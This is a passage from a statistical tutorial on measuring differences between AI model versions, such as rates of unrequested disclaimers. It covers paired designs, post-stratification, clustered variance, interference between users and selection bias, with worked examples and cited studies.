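The paired run's 95% interval is 3.5 to 8.5 points, which excludes zero. With 1,000 randomised users, the double-Hájek standard error was 4.3 points, and the company would need about 11,000 users to match the paired run's precision.

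The standard error is the same in the second case, where newcomers' disclaimer rate rises from 20% to 30%, because the same share of prompts changes. In a paired run, precision depends on how often the two versions differ rather than on how common disclaimers are. If the new version reshuffled its disclaimers as described earlier, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

Pairing also strengthens the case for weighting. The unweighted estimate still centres on 2 points, but its interval narrows to about 1.1 to 2.9, far from the true effect. In a paired run, the weighted estimate has lower total error than the unweighted one above about 90 prompts, compared with about 750 users for the double-Hájek estimate when users were randomised.

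### Variation between generations

When a model's replies vary, Δᵢ is the difference between the two versions' long-run disclaimer rates on prompt i. Let vᵢ be the variance of a single reply's outcome on that prompt, added up over the two versions. If the evaluator runs each version K times on every prompt:

Variance ≈ (1/E[n]) × population average of wᵢ × [(Δᵢ − τ)² + vᵢ/K]

Reruns shrink only the second term. How much they help depends on how much replies to the same prompt vary, which can't be determined from the overall disclaimer rates. In the first case, the old version's 80% rate for newcomers could mean that 80% of their prompts always get a disclaimer, or that every prompt has an 80% chance of one. The table compares fixed replies with the opposite extreme, in which all prompts in a group have the same chance of a disclaimer and each reply is an independent draw.

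| Replies | Runs per version | Standard error, weighted | Standard error, known shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Any number | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Random | 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Random | 10 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Random | 100 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

With random replies and one run per version, the post-stratified standard error is the same as for 2,000 randomised users. The only benefit of pairing is then twice as many replies per prompt, because pairing cancels only stable differences between prompts, and there are none within a group.

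Large weights magnify this noise too, so the company should mainly rerun newcomers' prompts. Running each of those prompts ten times and each developer prompt once takes 2,800 runs per version and gives a standard error of 0.82 points, compared with 10,000 runs and 0.71 points if every prompt is run ten times.

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many pairs of models and found that variation between generations is usually larger than variation from sampling questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling questions was typically less than half of that from generation. It was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Averaging 36 replies per task would cut the total standard error in that comparison by about three quarters. The balance depends on temperature,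 which controls how random a model's replies are. On the coding test CRUXEval, most of the noise came from generation at a temperature of 0.8 and from question sampling at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. All of these tests score correctness, so the balance could differ for a behaviour such as adding disclaimers.

Some evaluators run a whole test several times and report the spread of the averages. That spread leaves out the error from sampling prompts, because every run uses the same prompts. It also measures generation noise poorly. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, it was about 500 times as variable as an estimate based on the spread of replies within each question.

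### Post-stratifying a paired difference

With randomised users, post-stratification cut the standard error in the first case from 4.3 points to 3.1, even when the company estimated the population shares from the weights. In a paired run with estimated shares, it changes nothing. Let Zₖ be the total weight of the sampled prompts in stratum k, and Z the total weight of the sample. The estimated share of the stratum is Zₖ/Z, and its estimated effect is the weighted mean difference within it. The post-stratified estimate is therefore:

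sum over strata of (Zₖ/Z) × (1/Zₖ) × (sum of wᵢΔᵢ in stratum k) = (1/Z) × (sum of wᵢΔᵢ over the sample)

Zₖ cancels, leaving exactly the weighted estimate, for any weights and any strata, however well the strata predict the outcome. With randomised users, the totals do not cancel because each arm has its own total weight in each stratum.

Post-stratifying with known population shares does help. When all prompts in a stratum have the same weight, wₖ, it lowers the variance by approximately:

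(1/E[n]) × sum over strata of fₖwₖ(τₖ − τ)²

Here fₖ is the stratum's population share and τₖ is its effect. Because the formula contains effects but not outcome rates, a covariate helps only if it predicts the difference between the versions. The next table gives the standard errors for the first case, where replies are fixed.

| What the company estimates | Weighted, or post-stratified with estimated shares | Post-stratified with known shares |
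|---|---|---|
| Difference between versions | 1.29 points | 1.27 points |
| New version's rate alone | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |

The two groups' effects are 4 and 6 points from the average effect, but their disclaimer rates under the new version are 34 and 51 points from the average rate. If the test happens to contain 220 prompts from newcomers and 780 from developers, instead of 200 and 800, the weighted difference rises from 6 points to 6.3, and the weighted rate from 56% to 58.4%.

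If the new version raised both groups' rates by 10 points, experience would still predict disclaimers very well, but post-stratifying on it would not make the estimated difference more precise. A covariate that predicts where the versions disagree is more useful, though the gain may still be small. Suppose, as in the earlier example with task type, that every change occurs in newcomers' requests for something other than advice. Post-stratifying on experience and task type, with known shares, lowers the standard error from 1.27 points to 1.20. Most of the variance remains because only one in five of those requests changes.

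### Prompts that nobody sampled

All these formulas need an inclusion probability for each prompt. A company that draws prompts from its own logs can set that probability, but replaying a logged conversation may not reproduce what happens in live use. The formulas also assume independent draws, and multiple prompts from one user are not independent.

A prompt that an evaluator wrote by hand has no inclusion probability to invert, because the evaluator did not draw it from a list of users' prompts.

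The evaluator can still sort handwritten prompts by type and weight each type by its share of user traffic. The arithmetic is the same as in post-stratification, but the prompts are not a random sample of user traffic, so the estimate is right only if the handwritten prompts of each type show the same average effect as users' prompts of that type. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the same evaluator wrote another set in the same way. Writing more prompts reduces the standard error but does not correct for the evaluator's habits.

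Style is one reason to doubt that prompts of the same type are interchangeable. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite the prompts of three benchmarks in the voices of 1,200 invented personas, such as a taxi driver with a high-school education, while keeping the content the same. They then tested ten open-weight models on the rewritten prompts. On commonsense questions, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy was 78% for the best-scoring quarter of personas and 73% for the worst-scoring quarter. On data-science code, it was 18% and 12%.

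The same scores were used to select the two groups and to measure the gap between them, so part of the gap may be chance. The rewritten prompts are also a language model's imitation of how people write. The experiment therefore shows that wording can matter within a topic, but it doesn't measure the error in any given handwritten test. In a comparison of two versions, wording causes bias only if it changes the difference between them.

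### Prompt types missing from the test

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) studies how to compare systems for a stated mix of prompts. Hait's method, like the other weighting methods, requires a positive chance of sampling from every stratum in the target population. If the company's test had no prompts from newcomers, every observed difference would be 0, and so would every weighted average of those differences.

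An analyst may not notice that a type is missing, because dividing by the total weight spreads its share over the types that are present. This amounts to assuming that the missing type has the average effect of the others.

Suppose 10% of users' requests include a photograph, the test has none, and the estimated effect for the other 90% is 6 points. The effect on the missing requests could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so the population effect could be from 0.9 × 6 − 10 = −4.6 points to 0.9 × 6 + 10 = 15.4 points. These limits ignore sampling error, and a larger test of the same kind would not narrow them. If the company assumes that the missing effect lies between those of developers and newcomers, 0 and 10 points, the range shrinks to between 5.4 and 6.4 points, but only because of that assumption. The company could instead restrict its claim to requests without photographs, or collect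 some requests that include them.

Filters can also remove types of prompt after sampling. In the persona benchmark, the rewriting model refused 21% of the rewriting requests for the commonsense questions and 10% of those for the coding tasks. For 18% of the commonsense questions, these refusals removed the versions for most personas. Truong and colleagues then discarded rewrites if a second check found that they had lost the information needed for the answer.

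### Strata built from model scores

Truong and colleagues expected easy prompts to survive this filtering more often than hard ones, which would make the models look better than they are. They corrected for this by post-stratifying on difficulty. They averaged each original prompt's score over the ten models, then grouped the prompts into ten strata by k-means clustering on those averages. They then averaged the surviving rewrites' scores within each stratum and weighted each average by the stratum's share of the original benchmark.

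This weighting restores the benchmark's mix of difficulty if, within each stratum, the lost prompts resemble those that remain. It does not make the result representative of users, because the target population is the original benchmark and no weights adjust the 1,200 personas to match the people who use any of the models.

The strata also depend on outcomes, because the models under test supplied the difficulty scores. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2013) analyses a common version of this practice. Researchers use the control group to fit a regression that predicts outcomes without treatment, sort everyone into groups by predicted outcome, and estimate the effect in each group. A control unit with an unusually low outcome lowers its own prediction when it is included in the regression, so it is more likely to be placed in the low group. That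 group's control mean is then too low and its estimated effect too high, while the same process makes the estimated effect in the high group too low.

Abadie and colleagues discuss a study of grants for students in Wisconsin, which found no overall effect on whether students stayed enrolled. When the researchers sorted students by predicted persistence, the grant appeared to raise enrolment by 17 points in the bottom third and lower it by 15 points in the top third. The bias produces this pattern, and the estimates did not appear in a later paper by the same researchers. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but Abadie and colleagues found it large enough to change the conclusions of two well-known experiments.

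With prompts, the mistake can be much cruder. Suppose the old and new versions each add a disclaimer to their reply to any prompt with probability one half, so changing versions has no effect. An evaluator runs each version once on every prompt and sorts the prompts by whether the old version added a disclaimer. Among prompts where it did, the old version's rate is 100% by construction and the new version's is about 50%, so the apparent effect is about −50 points. Among the other prompts, it is about +50 points.

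These false effects cancel only when the evaluator weights the strata by their shares of the test. If the evaluator instead gave the second group a weight of 60%, believing that to be its share of users' prompts, the post-stratified estimate would be 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 points.

The remedy is to assign each unit to a stratum without using its own outcome. Abadie and colleagues do this in two ways. They either leave each control unit out of the regression that predicts its outcome, or repeatedly split the control group, fit the regression on one part and estimate effects with the other, much as Kim and colleagues do for post-stratification. A simpler option for an evaluator of language models is to run the old version twice on every prompt, form the strata from the first run and measure the effect with the second. In the coin-toss example, both strata would then correctly show no effect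 on average.

Truong and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because they form strata from scores on the original prompts, estimate performance from scores on the rewritten ones, and report averages over all strata. Comparing original with rewritten scores within a stratum would be riskier. The hardest stratum would include some prompts on which the models scored low by chance the first time, so rewriting would seem to raise scores there and, for the opposite reason, lower them in the easiest stratum.

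### When new weights change scores but not rankings

Reweighting prompts can change every model's score without changing the models' ranking. Hait tested this on public results for 15 language models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU benchmark, each asked under 100 prompt templates. The strata were MMLU's 57 subjects. Hait compared three sets of weights: one counted every subject equally, one counted every question equally, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. All 15 models kept the same rank under all three. The table shows the top three models.

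| Model | Equal subjects | Equal questions | Science emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 79.7% | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% |
| Falcon-180B | 68.1% | 67.4% | 64.7% |

Giving science subjects more weight lowered these scores by 2 to 3 points compared with weighting all subjects equally, but changed the gaps between neighbouring models by less than 1 point. The science subjects were harder for all three models, so the models' scores fell by similar amounts.

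Llama led Mixtral, the other top-two model, by 0.3 to 31.6 points in every subject, so no choice of subject weights could have reversed their order. Different weights could still have changed the size of the lead a great deal. Hait notes that the three sets of weights are close to one another, so the result is weak evidence about a deployment with a very different mix of requests.

Truong and colleagues report much larger potential changes in rank. In their simulation of an official leaderboard for the data-science coding tasks, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14, depending on which personas wrote the prompts. But the simulation changes one model's score and holds the others fixed. In their experiment, the personas that lowered one model's scores tended to lower the others' too, with an average correlation between models of 0.44 on these tasks and 0.84 on conversational questions. Most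 of the ten models moved only one or two places when all of them answered the rewritten prompts. The models differed widely in ability, so closely matched models might change places more often.

### Rare behaviours and small samples

Many of the behaviours that evaluators look for are rare, and a small stratum of the sample may contain no cases. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of newcomers' prompts and never in developers', which makes the population rate 0.6%. The company's test has about 200 prompts from newcomers, so the expected number of cases is two, but there is a 13% chance of none. If there are none, the estimated rate is zero, and so is the estimated standard error, because the usual formula calculates variance from the variation in the data.

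Wang considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions, but for a rare behaviour the number of cases matters as well as the number of prompts. With 200 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 86% of the time, and almost all the misses occur in tests that found no cases.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to find better methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 prompts. For a single yes-or-no rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which still has width when no cases are observed. For 0 cases in 200 prompts, it runs from 0 to 1.9%. For a paired difference in yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one change in each direction to the observed counts. If two versions behave identically on 50 prompts, the usual interval has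 zero width, but the Bonett-Price interval runs from −5.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals at these sample sizes. Most were too narrow, and for paired yes-or-no outcomes none reached 95% coverage even with 100 prompts. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 prompts, a limit that is partly a judgement call.

The standard Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals do not use sampling weights. If the company found no cases in its 1,000 prompts, a Wilson interval for the whole test would have an upper limit of 0.4%, but that limit mostly describes developers. Separate Wilson intervals would have upper limits of 1.9% for newcomers and 0.5% for developers. Weighting these by population share gives 0.6 × 1.9% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 1.3%. This limit is cautious because both rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once, but it reflects how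 few newcomers' prompts the company has.

Requiring a separate guarantee for every stratum can take far more questions when there are many strata. In Hait's replay of the MMLU results, the evaluator kept drawing questions until an interval designed for repeated checking showed that Llama was ahead of Mixtral. With equal subject weights, one interval for the overall difference typically needed 305 questions, while combining 57 intervals, one for each subject, needed about 30,000. Hait describes the second method as deliberately conservative, and sharper methods exist for a single overall result.

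Intervals designed for repeated checking matter because adding prompts to a test is easy. An evaluator who keeps adding prompts until an ordinary interval excludes zero will too often find an effect that doesn't exist. In Hait's simulation of two equally good systems, this procedure led to the false conclusion that one particular system was better 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

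In a paired test of a rare behaviour, only the prompts on which the two versions differ provide evidence of a change. For yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. Even if all the changes are in the same direction, the test needs at least five to reach significance at the 5% level. If the new version introduces a behaviour on 1% of prompts, the evaluator needs about 800 prompts for a 90% chance of seeing at least five changes.

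Rerunning the same prompts can substitute for sampling new ones only if the behaviour appears at random on each run. If every prompt has a 1% chance of triggering it, ten runs on each of 200 prompts are as informative as one run on each of 2,000. But running the same 200 prompts again adds no information if 1% of prompts trigger the behaviour every time and the rest never do.

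## Whether the variance results hold when the units are users

Neyman's variance applies to a randomised test of users if each user supplies one outcome and no user's outcome depends on which version another user receives. Tests of AI systems often break both conditions, because people send many messages and share the responses.

### Assigning users and counting messages

Suppose the company again gives each version to 500 of its 1,000 testers, but now records 20 messages from each person. An analyst who treats the 20,000 messages as the units can no longer rely on the post-stratification theorems of Miratrix and colleagues. Each user is then a cluster of messages, and assigning whole clusters to one version breaks both parts of the symmetry condition the theorems require.

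First, the possible choices of messages are not equally likely. For example, two users might have two messages each, with one user assigned to each version. There are six ways to choose two of the four messages for the first version, but only two can occur, because all of a user's messages get the same version.

Second, the choices in different strata are not independent. If the analyst sorts messages by topic, a user who asks for both code and advice gets the same version in both strata.

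If no user sends too large a share of the messages, the difference in means between the two sets of messages still converges to the average effect over messages as the number of users grows, but its variance is different.

### The clustered variance

Su and Ding (2021), in *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments*, derive the variance for experiments that assign whole clusters, such as villages or classrooms. Let M be the number of users and N the number of messages. For each user, add up how far the outcomes of all their messages under the new version lie from the overall mean under that version, then multiply by M/N. Call the result dᵢ(1), and define dᵢ(0) in the same way for the old version. In large samples:

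Var(difference in means) ≈ D₁²/M₁ + D₀²/M₀ − Dₑ²/M

M₁ and M₀ are the numbers of users on each version. D₁² and D₀² are the averages of dᵢ(1)² and dᵢ(0)² over all users, and Dₑ² is the average of (dᵢ(1) − dᵢ(0))². The formula is Neyman's, with users as the units and their summed deviations as the outcomes. The last term again can't be estimated. The "cluster-robust" standard error in most statistical software leaves this term out, so that standard error tends to be too large.

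An analysis that ignores the clusters usually errs in the other direction. If every message has the same effect, every user sends m messages, and the outcomes of two messages from one user have correlation ρ, then Su and Ding's result implies:

clustered variance / variance that treats messages as independent ≈ 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For example, suppose 20% of replies contain an unrequested disclaimer under both versions, so there is no effect. Treating the 20,000 messages as independent gives a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. The table shows the true standard error and the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level.

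| Correlation within users | Variance ratio | True standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 points | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.96 points | 25% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 1.46 points | 45% |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 1.99 points | 58% |

High correlations between each person's replies are plausible. In the first case of the running example, the gap between newcomers and developers would by itself produce a correlation of 0.56 under the old version. Post-stratifying users by experience would remove that part of the correlation.

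Extra messages from the same users soon add little precision. With a within-user correlation of 0.3, going from one message per user to 20 lowers the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.5, but an unlimited number would lower it only to 1.4. Doubling the number of users, with 20 messages each, would lower it to 1.0.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. It recommends reporting the within-cluster correlation in clustered designs, which would help other researchers plan the size of their own tests. It also recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. In the first case, with one outcome per user, the company's post-stratified test of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. At 0.5%, the chance falls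 to 20%, and the company would need about 3,500 users to raise it to 80%.

### Analysing each user's mean

The simplest remedy is to average each user's outcomes and analyse the 1,000 averages. The company then analyses the same units that it assigns. Athey and Imbens point out that all the methods for completely randomised experiments then apply directly. The company can post-stratify these averages by account age, or weight them by inverse inclusion probability, using the formulas already given. If every user sends 20 messages, the estimate is the same as before, and the ordinary standard error is now about right, at 1.46 points.

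The strata must describe users, not messages. To stratify by topic, an analyst can group users by the topic each asked about most before the test.

If the company randomises users within strata, the usual robust standard error is generally too large, because it doesn't account for the balance the design achieved. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) gives a correction that makes the standard error accurate in large samples.

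The choice between messages and user means matters much more when a few people send most of the messages. Suppose 990 testers send 10 messages each and ten testers send 1,010 each, again totalling 20,000. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the message-level difference is about 7 points, nearly three times what it would be with one message from each tester. With user means, it is about 1.5 points.

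A normal approximation would also be unreliable for the message-level estimate, because ten people send half the messages. Su and Ding's large-sample results require the largest cluster's share of all units to shrink towards zero as the number of clusters grows, but here each heavy user sends 5% of the messages. They recommend a regression on cluster totals that adjusts for cluster size, which is more precise in large samples, but they warn that it is less robust when some clusters are extremely large.

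### Users, hours and messages

User means are more precise in this example, but they estimate a different quantity from the message-level difference, which weights people by how much they write. Su and Ding illustrate the choice with a trial that assigned whole communities to a programme against smoking. The average over people matters if the aim is to get individuals to stop smoking, and the average over communities matters if the aim is to lower the smoking rate in a community.

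*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) explains when the two averages differ. For a difference in means or proportions, they differ only if the effect varies with cluster size. For an odds ratio, they typically differ even if only the outcomes vary with cluster size, so a company that reports odds ratios needs to be more careful about which average it is estimating.

Heavy users can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose the new version raises newcomers' disclaimer rate by 10 points and lowers developers' by 3. Each developer sends ten times as many messages as each newcomer and spends four times as many hours with the assistant.

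| What the average counts equally | Newcomers' weight | Developers' weight | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60% | 40% | +4.8 points |
| Hours of use | 27% | 73% | +0.5 points |
| Messages | 13% | 87% | −1.3 points |

The new version therefore adds disclaimers for the average user and removes them from the average message.

Bugni and colleagues give a similar example, in which a programme raises outcomes by 1 in schools with 40 pupils and lowers them by 2 in schools with 10. The two kinds of school are equally common, so the average effect is −1/2 over schools and +2/5 over pupils. If researchers sample 10 pupils from each large school and 5 from each small one, the simple difference in means estimates 0, which matches neither average. Other sampling rules could produce values from −1.72 to 0.93.

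A limit on how many messages a company stores has the same effect. If newcomers send 10 messages and developers 100, but the company keeps only the first 30 from each person, the difference in means estimates +1.3 points, which is neither the average over users nor the average over messages. The mistake is also common in economics. Bugni and colleagues reviewed the cluster experiments that one journal published from 2018 to 2022 and found that as many as a third used an analysis that does not necessarily recover either average. Most of the papers did not explicitly discuss which average the researchers wanted to estimate.

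The target also determines how unrepresentative a sample is. Developers were 80% of the company's recruits, which is far from their 40% share of users but close to their 87% share of messages. In the first case, the unweighted effect of 2 points is 4 points below the effect over users but only 0.7 points above the effect over messages. To estimate the average over messages, the company would multiply each tester's sampling weight by their usual number of messages. Newcomers would then have a relative weight of 3 and developers 5, which would raise Kish's effective sample size from 500 to 971.

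Message counts need to be measured before the test. Bugni and colleagues treat cluster size as a characteristic that the treatment cannot change, which is reasonable for schools but not for an assistant's users. Suppose the new version leads newcomers to send 15 messages instead of 10 and changes nobody's disclaimer rate. With rates of 80% for newcomers and 5% for developers, who send 100 messages each, the share of all replies with a disclaimer rises from 14.8% to 18.8%, only because newcomers send a larger share of the messages. Neither user means nor an average weighted by pre-test message counts would show an effect.

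### One behaviour counted two ways

Published figures show how far user and message rates can differ. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

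The user rates are about seven and five times the message rates. The figures are heavily rounded, so the first ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. OpenAI also gives rates for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but their ratio means little because the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

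OpenAI's user rate counts anyone who shows signs during the week, whether in one message or in fifty, so it is not a mean over users in the sense used above. If both figures describe the same week, the first row implies that an affected user sends about one seventh as many messages showing signs as the average user sends in total. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, an affected user would send about five that show signs.

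Counting users in this way makes the rate depend on how long the company observes them and how much they write. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of containing a disclaimer, 18% of people who received 20 replies would see at least one, and 33% of people who received 40. The message rate would be 1% in both groups. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, so the share of users who encounter a behaviour each week can rise even when the model has not changed. In a randomised test, the share can also rise because the new version encourages people to write more.

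### Which people the weights should represent

After choosing users or messages as the unit, an evaluator still has to decide which users to study. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should define the target population, distinguish it from the sample, and report how the two compare overall and in each arm. They should also state where the findings do not apply. The guidelines do not explain how to correct a mismatch with weights.

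Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gives a detailed example of choosing a target population. In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, used the research platform Prolific to survey 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. The stated target is US adults who use AI, not the general public.

No census lists AI users, so Zou estimated the make-up of that population. For each combination of age and education, Zou multiplied the number of adults in census data by a rate of AI use estimated from Pew Research Center surveys. The weights come from raking, which adjusts them repeatedly until the sample matches the target on each characteristic separately. The estimates are Hájek means, with standard errors that allow for the unequal weights.

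Zou compared several sets of weights on four results: the shares of people whose main assistant was ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the share concerned about how companies use their data. The last column gives each set's average difference from the default weights across the four results.

| Weights | Mainly ChatGPT | Mainly Gemini | Effective sample size | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
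| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 1,999 | 0.6 points |
| AI users, by age and education (default) | 58.2% | 25.4% | 1,800 | – |
| AI users, also by industry | 58.0% | 25.2% | 1,320 | 0.7 points |
| AI users, also by inferred income and employment | 55.5% | 27.3% | 890 | 1.6 points |
| General public | 52.0% | 30.5% | 620 | 3.6 points |

Weighting to the general public changed the results the most and reduced precision the most, because it gave large weights to the kinds of people who seldom use AI and so were scarce in the sample. Zou concludes that the choice of population matters far more than the details of the weighting. HUMAINE's census weights would therefore poorly suit a company studying its own users.

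The close agreement between the weights for AI users is weaker evidence than it looks. The unweighted sample already resembled the target in age and education, so the default weights had little to correct. Every set of weights also relies on the same Prolific members, and the 2026 guidelines give recruits from such platforms as an example of people who are unusually comfortable with technology. Finally, the comparison covers only shares, and treatment effects could be more or less sensitive to the choice of target.

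Zou's default target counts every AI user equally, so it does not describe the average message or task. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, it was the main coding assistant. The coding figure also counts each person equally, regardless of how much code they write.

### A randomised experiment within the survey

The survey also included a randomised experiment in which each person chose between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither, six times. The plans varied at random in price, whether employees could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. From these choices, Zou estimates that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training.

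Each respondent here is assigned several combinations of features, so the comparison does not depend on who landed in which arm. For conclusions about this sample, an analyst can reasonably treat the choices as separate experiments if one choice doesn't influence the next. For conclusions about all AI users, however, the sampled units are the 1,999 people, not their roughly 12,000 choices. Someone who dislikes human review will probably avoid it in all six choices. Zou's results suggest that this matters, because the most concerned users would pay more than $15 to avoid it. An interval for the population should therefore cluster the choices by respondent. The model Zou describes treats the random part of each choice as independent, and the table of dollar values gives no intervals.

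The experiment's target population is also less clear than that of the rest of the survey. The paper describes its estimates in general as weighted to AI users, but its account of the choice model mentions no weights. The model leaves out choices in which people rejected both plans, so its values describe people who would accept one of them. The randomised features can affect who accepts a plan, so this group is not fixed before the treatment. Nobody paid or used a different assistant, so the results concern stated preferences, not behaviour.

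### Interference between users

The analysis can account for clustering and the choice of target. Interference is harder to handle because it affects the potential outcomes themselves. If a user's outcome also depends on which versions their colleagues get, then instead of two potential outcomes, a user in a team of five has up to 32, one for each way of assigning versions to the team.

This can happen in several ways:

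- **Shared workspaces.** An assistant reads a team's documents before it answers. If the new version has filled those documents with disclaimers, the old version may copy the style.
- **Answers passed between users.** A tester on the old version pastes in a reply that a colleague got from the new one and asks for changes.
- **Agents that communicate.** One user's agent leaves notes or code that another user's agent reads and builds on.

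*Principles and Guidelines* lists such spillover as a threat to AI trials and gives the example of an employee who shares AI-written templates with colleagues in the control group. Spillover usually makes the arms more alike. Suppose a quarter of the newcomers on the old version work from text that the new version wrote, and so receive disclaimers at the new version's rate. In the first case, the disclaimer rate among newcomers on the old version rises from 80% to 82.5%, and the estimated effect on newcomers falls from 10 points to 7.5. The estimate for the population falls from 6 points to 4.5, and neither correct weights nor a larger test would remove this bias.

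The variance formulas also no longer apply. S₁² and S₀² describe outcomes with everyone on the same version, but the company observes people in mixed teams, so it can no longer estimate them from its two arms. It can't estimate the terms for individual effects, Sₑ² and C, either, because they depend on the same pairs of outcomes. One person's assignment also now affects several people's outcomes, which creates covariances between users that the formulas leave out. Post-stratification does not help if the influence crosses strata, for instance when developers share templates with newcomers.

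Assigning whole teams to a version solves much of this problem. If people influence only their own teammates, each team again has two potential outcomes, one with everyone on the new version and one with everyone on the old. The clustered variance then applies, with teams in place of users. The comparison also matches the usual release decision, which is whether to move everyone to the new version.

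Assigning teams instead of individuals lowers precision, however. Suppose the 1,000 testers belong to 50 teams of 20 and each contributes one outcome. If the disclaimer rate is 20% and teammates' outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, assigning teams raises the standard error from 2.5 to 4.3 points. Each arm also has only 25 teams, so post-stratification can use only a few strata. Those strata must describe teams, such as those with mostly newcomers, because teammates always get the same version.

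Team assignment does not stop people from using another company's assistant or borrowing a friend's account, so the guidelines recommend tracking what people actually use while keeping the main comparison between the groups as assigned. They also recommend fixing the model version, because a silent update halfway through a trial would make "the new version" two different treatments. These precautions are sensible, but the framework is new and has not yet had a pilot test or a systematic review by other researchers.

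Assigning users in groups helps only if the company can divide them so that users in one group do not affect those in another. If every agent in the test can read and write to one shared code repository, all the users belong to a single cluster, and no assignment within it gives a comparison free of that influence. The company would have to run separate copies of the repository, and the number of copies, rather than the number of users or agents, would then determine how precise the test could be.

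## Whether measured covariates capture the gap between test and deployment

In the running example, account age fully explains why developers are over-represented in the test. In practice, people also join tests for reasons that a company doesn't record, and neither post-stratification nor weights estimated from recorded covariates can correct for those.

### The assumption that both methods share

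Unless the company set the inclusion probabilities itself, both methods assume that sampled and unsampled users in the same stratum respond alike. To estimate an effect, the company needs the average effect among the newcomers it recruits to match the average among all newcomers, apart from chance. To estimate a single rate, it needs the two groups' average outcomes to match, again apart from chance. Post-stratification applies the sampled newcomers' result to all 600,000 newcomers, and weighting does the same by giving each sampled newcomer a weight of 3.

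Suppose the company knows when each person opened an account, but not whether they had used another company's assistant before. Half of its new users are using an AI assistant for the first time, and the other half switched from a rival. First-time users seldom volunteer for tests.

| Newcomers | Share of all newcomers | Share of newcomers in the test | Old version | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
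| First-time users | 50% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| Switchers | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

As in the first case, the average effect is 10 points among all newcomers, but it is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points among the newcomers in the test. Post-stratification therefore gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 points. Weighting gives the same estimate, since each arm has about 100 newcomers with a weight of 3 and 400 developers with a weight of 0.5, and (100 × 3 × 4 + 400 × 0.5 × 0)/500 = 2.4. The unweighted estimate is 0.8 points and the true effect is 6, so both corrections close less than a third of the gap.

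Doubly robust estimation would also give 2.4 points, because its weights and outcome model use the same incomplete records. With 100,000 testers, the 95% interval would run from about 1.8 to 3.0 points and exclude the true value.

If the company had drawn its testers with known probabilities, the weights would be 7.5 for first-time users and 1.875 for switchers. The weighted estimate would then average 6 points, even if the company did not know who was a first-time user.

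### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact expression for this kind of error in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018). Let Rᵢ be 1 if unit i is in the data and 0 otherwise, and let f be the fraction of the population in the data. The sample mean is the population average of RᵢYᵢ divided by f, so its error is the covariance between R and Y divided by f. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives:

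sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and being in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Meng's identity gives the error of the one sample the analyst has, whereas the earlier covariance formula gave the average error over repeated samples. The identity holds even if the analyst's sample wasn't drawn at random.

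Even a very small correlation can cause a large error when the sample is a small part of the population. In the first case of the running example, the unweighted test estimates the new version's disclaimer rate as 22% instead of 56%. With 1,000 testers out of a million users, a correlation of −0.022 produces that error. In a simple random sample of any size from the same users, the correlation would typically be about 0.001 above or below zero.

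Post-stratifying removes the error that comes from the mix of strata, but the identity still applies inside each stratum. In the example with first-time users, suppose the new version only adds disclaimers. Among those users, the correlation between joining the test and the individual effect is then about −0.004, which makes their estimated effect 6 points too low. The company can't calculate this correlation because it depends on people who are not in the test.

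The identity also shows how little a very large sample may be worth. Its error is about as large as that of a simple random sample of this size:

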